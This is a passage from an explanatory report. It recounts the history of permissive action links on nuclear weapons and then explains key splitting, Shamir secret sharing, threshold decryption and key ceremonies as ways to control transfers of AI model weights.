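The United States also placed Jupiter missiles in Italy (30) and Turkey (15). These required two keys but were under NATO's Supreme Commander instead of a joint arrangement between two governments. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy worried that someone might fire the missiles in Turkey without authority. He apparently did not fully trust the American key to prevent this, because he had the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than allow a launch without the president's explicit permission.

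### The inspection of 1960

In November and December 1960, five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, led by Representative Chet Holifield, toured nuclear weapons sites in Europe. In a letter to Kennedy the following February, the committee (1961) counted more than fifteen installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, and called the custody system "fictional".

Aircraft on alert worried the inspectors most. In January 1960 NATO's Supreme Commander had decided to keep some strike aircraft, including some that belonged to allies, ready for immediate take-off with complete nuclear weapons aboard. At bases in Germany and Turkey the inspectors found such aircraft on the runway with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, asked the sentry at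 the German base what he would do if the pilot suddenly tried to take off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

The sentry met NATO's definition of custody, because a pilot would have had to defy an armed guard to take the weapon. But the sentry was a teenager who would have had to recognise an unauthorised take-off within seconds and fire on an ally. He had no colleague to check his judgement, so the arrangement fell short of even an ordinary two-person rule.

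The subcommittee had "serious doubt" that these alert procedures complied with section 92, and accused the Defense and State Departments of ignoring the intent of the law. It wanted Congress either to approve joint possession openly or to have it stopped. It suggested that at least two American guards accompany every weapon in transit, whatever security the host government provided, and that American units have their own vehicles to evacuate warheads and means to destroy them. It also recommended a permissive action link on all nuclear weapons in NATO Europe.

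The State Department's Office of Special Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters (1961) questioned the committee's impartiality, writing in its appraisal of the report that the members had found what many of them hoped to find. That may be true, since Holifield had been warning of a loss of civilian control for months before the trip. But the executive branch disputed the legal meaning of the alert procedures far more than their existence. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) later judged that the report might have been the "decisive blow" that took control of the weapons away from the military, just after it had won custody of them.

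### Kennedy's order

Kennedy took office a few weeks before Holifield's letter arrived. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* of his national security directives includes one dated 6 April 1961 on securing nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use. Kennedy also suspended further dispersal of weapons for allied forces while his staff reviewed the policy.

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It committed the government to buy PALs for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use it. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had given him five options. The narrowest covered only the Jupiter warheads and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, which the Atomic Energy Commission thought it could equip by June 1963.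 Kennedy chose the widest, which added American weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. That option would take until August 1964 and cost about $23 million.

Wiesner listed four things a PAL might be for, in order of technical difficulty:

- stopping a single deranged person;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or in battle;
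- making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

He thought earlier measures had already achieved part of the first aim and that the available locks would probably complete it. The locks would also deter unauthorised use by troops. But he told Kennedy that nobody could fully achieve the last aim until engineers built a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

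In *The secret code is 00000000*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) argued that PALs were meant to guard against physical capture, a threat that had "nothing to do with our own launch officers". Allies might take the weapons, or a Soviet advance might overrun them. Wiesner's memo supports the emphasis on Europe but not the complete exclusion of American personnel, because it mentions unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces". A PAL is an obstacle to anyone without the code, whatever their nationality.

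Senior officers resisted the order. According to *When your security is too secure*, a message to a cryptography mailing list in November 2025, many generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took the locks as a sign that he distrusted them. PALs eventually appealed to the Pentagon because they allowed it to move weapons closer to the front. Commanders without PALs had to choose between keeping nuclear shells far to the rear and risking their capture. The locks let them disperse the weapons and still decide later whether to release the codes.

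The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) put the programme ahead of other work. But some battlefield weapons still had no PAL in the mid-1970s, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe had only mechanical combination locks.

### How the lock works

A locked permissive action link (PAL) interrupts the chain of electrical and mechanical steps a crew must complete to arm a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense defines a PAL as a device "included in or attached to" the weapon system, so part of the equipment may be outside the warhead. Most of the engineering is secret, but the general history of PAL development is public.

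The locks that Wiesner described in 1962 were simple. Bombs and long-range missiles would get an electromechanical switch that needed a preset number. For weapons that could not easily take the switch, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, which the weapon needed to work. Crews would keep the plugs for these weapons, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that destroyed their contents if someone forced them open. Wiesner had no hardware to offer for the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon for use near the front line, which was one of the hardest weapons to fit with a lock and the kind an enemy was most likely to capture.

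Designers soon realised that an intruder might bypass a lock on the outside of a weapon's circuitry without learning the code, so they placed later PALs deep inside the weapon. In 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory also tried to make the weapon ruin itself when someone tampered with it, since no lock is indestructible. By 1964 they had shown that this could work.

The Defense Department describes two disabling features that some weapons have. The active protection system detects an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys those components, so it still works if the custodian is dead or has fled. The command disablement system makes the warhead inoperable without an explosion, but a person has to activate it, as a custodian might when about to lose a base.

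A PAL also differs from the safety switches in a modern weapon, which stay open until they receive a particular electrical pattern. These switches protect against lightning, fire and crashes, so officials do not usually treat the pattern as secret. Only the PAL depends on a secret code, because it has to stop a thief, who might otherwise look the code up.

Public descriptions divide PALs into an early group of combination locks and five lettered categories. They differ on some details, such as whether Category A used a four-digit or five-digit code.

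| Type | Usual code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Early combination locks | 3 digits, later 4 or 5 | Block a circuit, a cavity or access to the arming controls; two people can each hold part of the later codes |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles, which the crew operates with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | Similar switch for bombs, which a crew can operate from the cockpit; later models limit wrong tries |
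| Category C | 6 digits | Locks out the user after too many wrong tries |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepts different codes for unlocking groups of weapons, training and disabling |
| Category F | 12 digits | Disables the weapon after repeated wrong tries |

A code of d digits has 10<sup>d</sup> possible values, so a four-digit code has 10,000. At ten seconds per attempt, with no limit on attempts, someone could try them all in about 28 hours. Six digits would take 116 days, and twelve digits more than 300,000 years. Limiting wrong attempts is a much easier way to protect the weapon than lengthening the code. If a six-digit lock allowed ten guesses before it disabled the weapon, a thief's chance of success would be ten in a million. An encrypted file of model weights can't have such a limit, because a thief can copy it and test keys on his own computers, so only the length of the key protects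 it.

Dividing a short code between two people gives limited protection, because someone who knows two digits of a four-digit code has only 100 possibilities left to try. The division still prevents one person from unlocking the weapon immediately, but only a limit on wrong tries stops that person from guessing the rest.

Category D added support for several codes, so a commander can unlock one group of weapons with a single transmission and leave the others locked. Crews can also practise with a training code that produces a realistic response but doesn't unlock anything.

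A PAL adds little protection if its code is kept beside the weapon. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the code, from a distant headquarters to the American custodian at the site. If the custodian held it, the weapon would be as ready to fire as before the lock existed and, apart from the custodian's own discretion, about as poorly protected. The protection also ends when someone releases the code. Crews of B-1 bombers on nuclear alert unlocked the PALs before take-off, so a separate coded system on the aircraft had to prevent unauthorised weapon release.

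By 1987 outside analysts believed the later PALs were strong enough that a thief with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code. A decade earlier an American admiral had claimed only that PALs reduced the probability of an unauthorised detonation. Nobody outside the weapons laboratories can test either claim, and the difference between them may reflect better locks or simply more confidence.

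### What the lock leaves to the guards

A PAL does not prevent theft, because a thief can load a locked bomb onto a lorry as easily as an unlocked one. American rules therefore require guards to deny access and, if that fails, to take any action necessary to regain control at once. The agency that designs the locks has separate programmes for recovering lost or stolen weapons.

Disabling a stolen warhead damages the parts that make it work but leaves the uranium or plutonium, which a state with its own weapons programme could reuse. The thief could also study the weapon's American design. Even with a perfect PAL, the theft would therefore be a serious loss to the owner, though the thief would not be able to detonate the weapon soon after stealing it.

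Recipients also have reason to worry about a lock that only the sender fully understands. When American officials considered offering Pakistan PAL technology to protect its arsenal, Pakistani officials feared that it might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their weapons. The offer also ran into legal obstacles, and the United States supplied helicopters, night-vision equipment and training instead.

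### Control against readiness

American planners want a nuclear weapon to work whenever the president orders its use and never otherwise. A PAL helps prevent use without that order, but it can also keep the weapon from working when the order has been given. If the headquarters with the code has been destroyed, or its radio message does not get through, the weapon cannot be used. Wiesner treated this as a problem of communications and management, and thought it manageable wherever a launch order could get through, but the military worried more about it.

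The best-known dispute concerns the Minuteman missiles that the United States kept in underground silos at home. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became an expert on nuclear command, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the codes meant to prevent unauthorised launches to 00000000. According to Blair, crews had to confirm the zeros as part of their launch checklist, and the codes stayed that way until 1977. The commanders feared that the real codes might not reach the crews in a war.

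The Air Force later disputed Blair's claim, telling the House Armed Services Committee that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. This could mean that the code was never set to zeros, which would contradict Blair, or only that nobody ever enabled a missile for launch with that code. The second reading is compatible with his account, since the United States has never fired a Minuteman in war. The denial therefore doesn't settle the matter, but Blair's claim rests on his own recollection.

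Bellovin pointed out that the Minuteman codes were not PALs in the strict sense. They controlled the launch of the missile, while a PAL is part of the weapon and still protects the warhead if someone removes it from the missile. The Pentagon had considered PALs for Minuteman, but in the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off a decision until they had seen a feasibility study. If Blair is right, the people who chose the code were responsible for the failure, and a better lock would not have prevented it.

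Britain did not fit PALs to its own weapons. Without them, Twigge and Scott noted, the head of RAF Bomber Command had practical control over Britain's strategic nuclear weapons and authority to attack the Soviet Union under certain conditions. Sir Kenneth Cross, who held the post during the Cuban missile crisis, later said he had repeatedly tried to reach the Air Ministry and got no answer. But his senior staff officer, Stewart Menaul, remembered continuous contact with both the Ministry and the Americans.

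If Cross's memory was right, both sides of the argument can use the episode. A code requirement would have disarmed a commander at the worst moment, because the ministry that had to supply the code did not answer. Without that requirement, he could have started a nuclear war on his own judgement while his government was out of reach.

Britain continued to rely on its crews rather than codes after Bomber Command was disbanded. The BBC reported in 2007 that, until the RAF retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998, crews armed them with a cylindrical key like those used for bicycle locks, and no code. British missile submarines can also fire without a code from London, so that they can retaliate if an attack has destroyed the government. The safeguards are the crew's discipline and a requirement that several people act. This arrangement suits a submarine at sea better than a bomb on another country's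 air base, because the submarine is not on a host country's territory.

### Hosts in conflict

American nuclear weapons abroad have twice been caught in a crisis involving their host countries. In July 1974, Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup there backed by Greece's military government. Greece and Turkey, both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their territory, came close to war. The United States reportedly removed its bombs from Greek and Turkish aircraft on alert and moved warheads from Greek air-defence units into storage.

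In 1974, during a dispute between two NATO members, almost certainly the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned that many battlefield nuclear weapons still had no permissive action link and that some local commanders wanted the weapons. Kennedy had ordered the links twelve years earlier, and it took two more years to finish installing them. Until then, the United States had to rely on moving the weapons out of reach, which works only if the host country allows it.

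The second crisis came on the night of 15 July 2016, when part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey, held by outside estimates about fifty American B61 nuclear bombs. Plotters used tanker aircraft from the base to refuel fighter jets taking part in the coup. The government closed the airspace around Incirlik, cut off its outside electricity and arrested its Turkish commander. American forces ran their part of the base on generators for about a week.

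There is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach the bombs, which were in underground vaults with American guards. But the episode showed that a host can control a base's gate, power supply and airspace, and the loyalty of the officer in charge, without touching a weapon. A second key in Turkish hands would not have been reassuring, since it was unclear that week which Turkish officers obeyed the government. The PALs did not depend on those officers' loyalty, as long as the codes were kept elsewhere.

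Ukraine is a longer example of possession without the codes. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory. It physically controlled the weapons, but Moscow controlled the electronic locks and the command system. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up. The locks had kept it from simply taking over a working arsenal, but possession was still valuable enough that other governments had to negotiate for the warheads.

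### Nuclear sharing in 2026

NATO still shares nuclear weapons, but far fewer than during the Cold War. It publishes no figures, but the most recent outside estimates put about 100 American B61 bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. In June 2025, more than sixty years after its last Thor missiles were retired, Britain said it would join the nuclear-sharing mission. It plans to buy twelve F-35A fighters, which can carry the bombs. That summer there were reports that American bombs had already returned to Lakenheath, but neither government confirmed them.

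The United States keeps custody of the bombs and control of the codes in peacetime. Allied pilots train to deliver them, and NATO says a mission would need approval from its Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. The host country no longer holds a key like the one used for Thor missiles. It can physically block a mission only by keeping its own pilots and aircraft on the ground, which would not stop American aircraft stationed in the same country.

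An owner about to hand over a dangerous object can give an ally a key or put a lock inside the object, depending on which failure the owner fears. The key gives the ally a veto over use as long as both sides follow the procedure, but it does not protect the object from an ally who decides to keep it. An internal lock still works after a seizure and delays the thief by hours to years, depending on the lock and the thief. The delay helps only if the owner notices the loss, has kept the code out of the thief's reach, and can do something useful before the lock fails.

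## Splitting a decryption key among several holders

Encrypted weights can't be used without the decryption key, roughly as a weapon with a permissive action link can't be used without its code. But an insider who holds the whole key can decrypt the weights alone after obtaining a copy of the ciphertext. A two-person rule can control access to the room where the key is kept. Splitting the key cryptographically goes further, because no single holder has the whole key and a chosen number of holders must combine their shares to rebuild it.

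### A short secret for a large file

The holders could split the weights instead of the key, but this would waste storage. The strictest form of secret sharing reveals nothing about the secret to a single holder, even one with unlimited computing power, and it requires each share to be at least as long as the secret. Five holders sharing a two-terabyte model this way would have to store at least ten terabytes between them and keep all of it secret.

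Krawczyk's *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993) avoids making every share as large as the file by encrypting the file once under a random key and applying secret sharing only to the key. It also splits the ciphertext into fragments. With five servers, any three of which can recover the file, each stores a fragment one-third the size of the file. Total storage is then about 1.67 times the file's size, compared with five times under ordinary secret sharing. The recipient of a weight transfer needs the whole ciphertext anyway, so the parties can leave it in one piece and give each holder a 32-byte share of the key, whatever the model's size.

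The secrecy of the file now depends on the encryption, which a thief with unlimited computing power could break. Krawczyk did not consider this a practical limitation, because most systems that use the strict form encrypt the shares for delivery anyway. But he warned that an insecure channel between the person who creates the shares and the recipients compromises the whole scheme.

Encrypting the key under a second key would not remove the need to split it among several holders. Shamir (1979) pointed out in *How to Share a Secret* that further encryption only changes the problem, because someone then has to guard the second key.

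### Why pieces of a key are weaker than shares

The obvious way to divide a 256-bit key is to cut it in half. Each holder then knows 128 bits and has 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities left to try, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. This is still far too many for any computer to try, so the method could be adequate for two holders.

The weakness appears with more holders. If eight people each hold 32 bits of a 256-bit key, seven of them have only about 4.3 billion possible keys left to try. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would finish in under five seconds, so seven people can recover a key that was supposed to require all eight. Six would need about 585 years on the same machine, or five hours on a million such machines. Krawczyk criticised a family of more sophisticated schemes for a similar fault. Their designers could measure how much information each extra share leaked, but not how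 useful it would be to an attacker.

Two holders can each keep a share that is as long as the key and reveals nothing about it on its own. For a 256-bit key, one holder gets 256 random bits, and the other gets the key with each bit flipped where the random string has a 1. Combining the two shares recovers the key. The method extends to any number of holders, but all of them must take part, so losing a single share makes the key unrecoverable.

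### Shamir's scheme

Shamir began with a puzzle from a mathematics textbook. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock, and each group needs a different lock, so there must be one for each of the 462 possible groups of five.

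Shamir's scheme uses geometry instead of padlocks. A dealer (the person or machine that creates the shares) hides the secret as the value of a straight line at x = 0, chooses the slope at random, and gives each holder a different point on the line. Any two holders can recover the secret because two points determine a line. One holder can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

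The arithmetic has to use remainders. With ordinary numbers, a holder who received the value 16 at x = 1 and knew that the slope was a positive whole number could conclude that the secret was below 16. Shamir therefore keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number, which removes any sense of larger and smaller. With the prime 17, the secret 11 and the random slope 5, the line is f(x) = 11 + 5x. Suppose the sender of a model, the recipient and an outside auditor each get a share:

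| Holder | x | 11 + 5x | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Recipient | 2 | 21 | 4 |
| Auditor | 3 | 26 | 9 |

If the recipient is absent, the sender and the auditor can rebuild the secret by interpolation, using their two points to find the line. From x = 1 to x = 3, the value changes from 16 to 9, a change of −7, which equals 10 modulo 17. Since x increases by 2, the slope is 10 / 2 = 5. The secret is the value at x = 0, which is 16 − 5 = 11.

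From his own share, the sender knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 16 modulo 17. A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 16, a secret of 1 would mean a slope of 15, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the 17 possible secrets. The dealer was equally likely to choose any slope, so the share leaves all 17 secrets as likely as they were before the sender received it, however much computing power he has.

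The argument fails if the dealer does not choose every slope with equal probability. If the dealer avoided a slope of zero because it looked careless, the sender could rule out 16 as the secret. Schneier (1992) warned in *Sharing Secrets Among Friends* that the scheme is only as good as its random number generator.

A real key needs a prime larger than 2<sup>256</sup>, or the dealer can break the key into blocks and share each one separately. For a quorum of t holders, the dealer uses a curve with t − 1 random coefficients:

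f(x) = secret + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>2</sub>x<sup>2</sup> + … + a<sub>t−1</sub>x<sup>t−1</sup>

Any t points determine the curve, and t − 1 points are compatible with every possible secret. The dealer can add a holder later by calculating another point, without changing the existing shares.

According to LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing*, George Blakley independently invented a different scheme in the same year as Shamir. Shamir thought Blakley's scheme was somewhat less efficient than his own. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, later connected shared-secret schemes with the control of nuclear weapons, where each of two governments may want a veto no matter how many officers the other sends.

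A plain quorum does not give each institution a veto, because it can be met with shares held entirely by one institution's staff. If the sender's staff hold three shares of a 3-of-5 scheme, the sender can rebuild the key alone, much as one company could approve withdrawals at Ronin. To prevent this, the dealer can first split the key between the two institutions so that both must act, and then split each institution's share among three of its employees so that any two can use it. A thief would then need two people from each institution. Shamir also described giving a company's president three shares so that he could sign a cheque alone. Doing this in a custody scheme would recreate the risk of a lone insider at the top of the organisation.

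### Bad shares, dishonest dealers and patient thieves

Basic secret sharing assumes that the dealer is honest and that holders return the shares they received. If the auditor returns 10 instead of 9, the calculation gives a slope of 14 and a secret of 2, the file decrypts to noise, and nobody can tell who was at fault. Adding the recipient's share would reveal that a share is wrong, because the three points would not lie on one line, but not which share, since any two of the points still define a line.

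Krawczyk proposed attaching a signature to each share so that an altered share fails verification. This works only if the cheating holders are too few to form a quorum and there are enough honest holders to form one without them, so most of the holders must be honest.

A signature does not help if the dealer cheats, since he can sign shares that do not fit together. In verifiable secret sharing, the dealer therefore publishes numbers that commit him to the line without revealing it. In the example, he could raise 64 to the power of the secret, 11, and to the power of the slope, 5, divide each result by 103, and publish the remainders, 14 and 93. The auditor, whose share is 9, calculates 64<sup>9</sup> and gets the remainder 8. He then calculates 14 × 93<sup>3</sup> from the published numbers and gets the remainder 8 again, so his point is on the line. The test works because 64<sup>11 + 5×3</sup>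 equals 64<sup>11</sup> × (64<sup>5</sup>)<sup>3</sup>, and because the remainders of the powers of 64 repeat every 17 steps, as the share arithmetic does. Anyone could work backwards to the secret from numbers this small, but nobody knows how to do that efficiently on an ordinary computer with numbers of realistic size.

A dealer who distributes correct shares has still seen the whole key and may have kept it. The holders can do without a dealer if each of them picks a random secret and slope, sends the others their points on that line, and adds the points received to their own. If the three secrets are 4, 9 and 15 and the slopes are 2, 6 and 14, the combined line has secret 11 and slope 5, modulo 17. It gives the same three shares as before, but nobody has held the whole key, 11.

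Splitting the key that encrypts the weights protects a transfer less than it seems to, because the machine that encrypts the file must hold the whole key while it does so. The holders can instead generate a public key for encryption and a private key for decryption, and divide only the private key among themselves. The sender's machine encrypts the weights under a fresh 256-bit key, encrypts that key under the holders' public key, and erases its unencrypted copy of the key. Until then the machine could leak the key, but this adds little risk because the machine also holds the weights in plaintext.

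A thief might also defeat a quorum by copying shares at different times, such as one in January and another in June. Shamir's defence was to change the shares regularly without changing the secret, by adding a new random line whose value at x = 0 is zero. Adding 3x to the example turns the shares 16, 4 and 9 into 2, 10 and 1. A thief who combined the sender's old share, 16, with the auditor's new one, 1, would get 15 instead of 11. The holders have to erase their old shares, or the thief can still copy two from the same period. Refreshing the shares doesn't help if someone has already rebuilt the key.

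### Decrypting without rebuilding the key

Threshold decryption lets the holders use a private key together. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, describe such schemes as distributed computations that perform the function of an ordinary cryptographic algorithm without combining the key in one place.

The arithmetic follows from Shamir's scheme. When the sender and the auditor rebuild the secret, they in effect multiply each share by a weight that depends only on who takes part, then add the results. Here the weights are 10 and 8, and 10 × 16 + 8 × 9 = 232, which leaves 11 after division by 17. In some public-key systems, decryption means raising a number from the ciphertext to the power of the private key. The sender can raise that number to the power 10 × 16, and the auditor can raise it to the power 8 × 9. Multiplying their answers gives the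 same result as using the whole key, without either showing the other a share.

In a weight transfer, threshold decryption produces the file's 256-bit key in one piece on the recipient's machine. It therefore protects the holders' private key, which they can reuse for the next transfer, but not the file's key. The holders could in principle decrypt the weights jointly too. But AES, the standard cipher for large files, works on 16-byte blocks, and a two-terabyte model has 125 billion of them. Processing every block jointly would probably be too slow to be worthwhile, and the output would still be plaintext weights. Keeping the weights divided while the model runs is a separate and harder task.

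The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American cryptographic standards, has been working on threshold schemes since at least March 2019, when it published its first report on the subject, but has not yet standardised one. In a January 2026 call, Brandão and Peralta asked cryptographers for designs, open-source code and performance measurements, which will inform later recommendations. Each threshold scheme submitted needs a proof that it withstands participants who actively cheat, and its designers must discuss how it could recover from a compromise.

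NIST lists 60 entries from three rounds of preview talks in 2026, including a scheme for verifiable sharing, several for generating keys without a dealer, and two for running AES jointly. It had not confirmed a deadline for the full submissions, and a company that buys threshold decryption now is choosing a design before they have been reviewed. If the company only wants to encrypt weights and share the key, it can already combine AES with Shamir's scheme, whose secrecy does not rest on any unproven assumption.

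### Hardware that enforces a quorum

A hardware security module (HSM) can also enforce a quorum, by blocking use of the key until enough holders have presented their credentials, often smartcards. Because the device always holds the complete key, its owner has to trust the manufacturer, the software and anyone who can reach the device. Shamir's scheme enforces the quorum mathematically, so there is no complete key to steal until enough holders combine their shares.

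A key kept in a hardware security module (HSM) need never leave the device. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), the modules that protect the internet's root key can automatically destroy it if they detect tampering. An HSM can also log each use and, like the permissive action link (PAL) on a nuclear weapon, limit wrong attempts. An encrypted file can do neither. These protections no longer apply if the HSM releases the file's key to a server to decrypt the weights, because the HSM can't control what the server does with the key.

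Organisations often combine the two methods. The HSM enforces a quorum for everyday use, and a set of shares lets the organisation rebuild a key if every device fails. The shares need at least as much protection as the device, because a thief who collects enough of them, along with the encrypted backup, can rebuild the key without it.

### Choosing the quorum

A larger quorum makes theft harder and loss more likely. Suppose each holder has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised and, separately, a 5 per cent chance of losing the share. A thief can rebuild the key by compromising at least t of the n holders, and the owner can no longer rebuild it if more than n − t shares are lost. For a 2-of-3 scheme, the chance of theft is 3 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>3</sup> = 0.00725, or about 0.73 per cent, and the chance of loss is the same.

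| Quorum | Chance of theft | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |

If each share independently has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen and a 5 per cent chance of being lost, requiring both of two holders makes theft of the key twenty times less likely than with a single holder, but nearly doubles the chance of losing it. A 3-of-5 scheme, in which any three of five holders can recover the key, is better than 2-of-2 on both counts. However, it needs five suitable holders, and hurried recruitment might push the rates above 5 per cent. Shamir recommended schemes like 2-of-3 and 3-of-5, in which the number of holders is one less than twice the number of shares required, because they tolerate as many stolen shares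 as lost ones.

A weight transfer may call for a different balance. If the holders lose the key, the sender still has the weights and can encrypt them again, so the loss is mainly time, but nobody can undo the damage once a thief has both the key and the ciphertext. With the rates above, an owner choosing between 2-of-2 and 2-of-3 should prefer 2-of-2 if a theft would do more than 19 times as much harm as losing the key, as it surely would for a frontier model. The owner should prefer 2-of-3 if the encrypted file is the only surviving copy.

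All these figures assume that holders are compromised and lose their shares independently. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of a single event that compromises everyone, such as a flaw in software they all use. The chance of theft for 3-of-5 then rises from 0.12 to 1.1 per cent, and no quorum can bring it below 1 per cent. Bybit's approvers had separate keys but shared a misleading display. An owner who already has five holders would usually gain more by giving them different equipment and employers than by recruiting two more.

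### The internet's root key

The longest-running public example of these methods protects the root signing key of the domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into the numerical addresses computers use. Computers can verify the system's answers through a chain of digital signatures that starts from this one key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) operates the key under contract from ICANN, which coordinates internet names.

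PTI, which manages the root under the name IANA, brings outsiders together to use the key, usually four times a year, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. At the ceremony on 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California, they were to sign the operating keys for the last quarter of the year and destroy two old HSMs. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the script, an annotated copy of it, the equipment's logs, a certificate of destruction and footage from three audit cameras.

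IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets two quorums. Three of seven "crypto officers" must activate the HSM and stay while it is active. In a separate scheme, five of seven key-share holders can rebuild the key that encrypts the backups, which is much like sharing the key to a file of weights. Both groups come from organisations unconnected with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. The lower quorum suits a ceremony that must take place every few months, while the higher one suits shares that leave the building and that PTI may never need.

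Each holder must prove once a year that their share of the key still exists. Without this test, a scheme can lose its safety margin unnoticed, since a 3-of-5 scheme works normally after two shares are lost and stops working when a third is lost.

Physical possession matters more here than secrecy. IANA publishes the PIN for all the smartcards, 11223344, in its policy. The PIN resembles the eight zeros allegedly used for Minuteman missiles, but IANA does not treat it as a secret. The cards stay in safe-deposit boxes inside the facility, and the officers hold the keys to the boxes.

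Under the same policy, trusted staff carry new key material between sites in sealed, tamper-evident bags. If temporary shares of the encrypting key travel too, several people must carry them separately so that no single courier can rebuild that key. PTI may not use the new signing key until every copy has arrived. If the chain of custody breaks on the way, PTI must treat the key as compromised and never put it into service.

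That rule is harder to apply to weights, because a compromised model is expensive to replace. The parties can still follow the same order of events. If every holder confirms receipt of a share before the ciphertext leaves the sender, the parties only need to generate a new key when a share is lost. After the ciphertext has left, re-encrypting the original doesn't protect copies encrypted under the old key.

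PTI could use the key without the outside officers. If they cannot attend and the signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows PTI to drill open their boxes, after arranging to film and attest the event. PTI could hardly do this secretly, since the officers would find the damaged boxes when they returned. The ceremony is therefore better at exposing misuse by the operator than at preventing it, which is enough for a key that other people can stop trusting and replace. It would not be enough for model weights, because exposing a theft does not recover them.

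Even experienced teams depart from the script. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, noted that the April 2025 ceremony was the first without exceptions since he took the role two years earlier. A company planning its first transfer should expect something to go wrong and decide beforehand who may approve a change.

### An election lost with one key

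When every holder of a split key must take part in decryption, one lost share is enough to prevent it. This happened in the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers. Voting for seven board positions ran from 13 October to 14 November on Helios, an electronic voting system that encrypts the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key material, and all three had to take part in decrypting the result. One of them, Moti Yung, lost his key, so the result could not be decrypted (IACR, 2025).

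In a statement reproduced in *When your security is too secure*, the association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that it could not obtain the final result. It had to annul the election even though the scheme had worked as designed and nobody had cheated or broken the encryption.

Decryption required all three trustees so that no two could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome. As heise online's *WTF* observed, the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. At the illustrative rates used above, a 3-of-3 scheme has a 14 per cent chance of loss. That is high for an election, where the votes exist in no other readable form and the only remedy is to repeat the vote.

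The association ran the election again from 21 November to 20 December. Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him, NDTV reported, and the association decided to require only two of the three keys in future. It also promised clearer written procedures for the trustees, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. A reader commenting on Schneier's post, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, pointed out that two trustees can now collude. At the same illustrative rates, moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 makes loss about 20 times less likely and theft 58 times more likely. That is probably the right choice for an academic society. A laboratory sending out a copy of its weights could reasonably keep requiring all three keys and accept that it will occasionally have to send the copy again.

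The association might also have kept its rule that every trustee must take part in decryption if it had asked each one to decrypt a sample ballot before voting opened. A key that was already missing would then have caused only a short delay. Losing a key after that would still have ruined the election, and the association has not said when Yung's key disappeared.

### After the holders have agreed

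A quorum of holders controls when the key is rebuilt. Shamir imagined a cheque-signing device that would rebuild a company's key from three executives' cards, sign, and then destroy its temporary copy. The quorum's protection depends on that last step, because whoever controls the machine that rebuilds a key may be able to copy it, and the holders cannot tell from their shares whether someone did.

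Erasing the key properly is not enough to protect the weights, because the machine has already used it to decrypt them. The recipient can run the decrypted model or copy it to another drive without the key, so a holder who later changes her mind cannot prevent either by withholding her share.

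## A weight transfer under two-person control, step by step

A developer cannot take back a decrypted copy of a model, so before any transfer it should ask whether the recipient needs a copy. An outsider who only wants to test the model can often do so while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

### Access without a transfer

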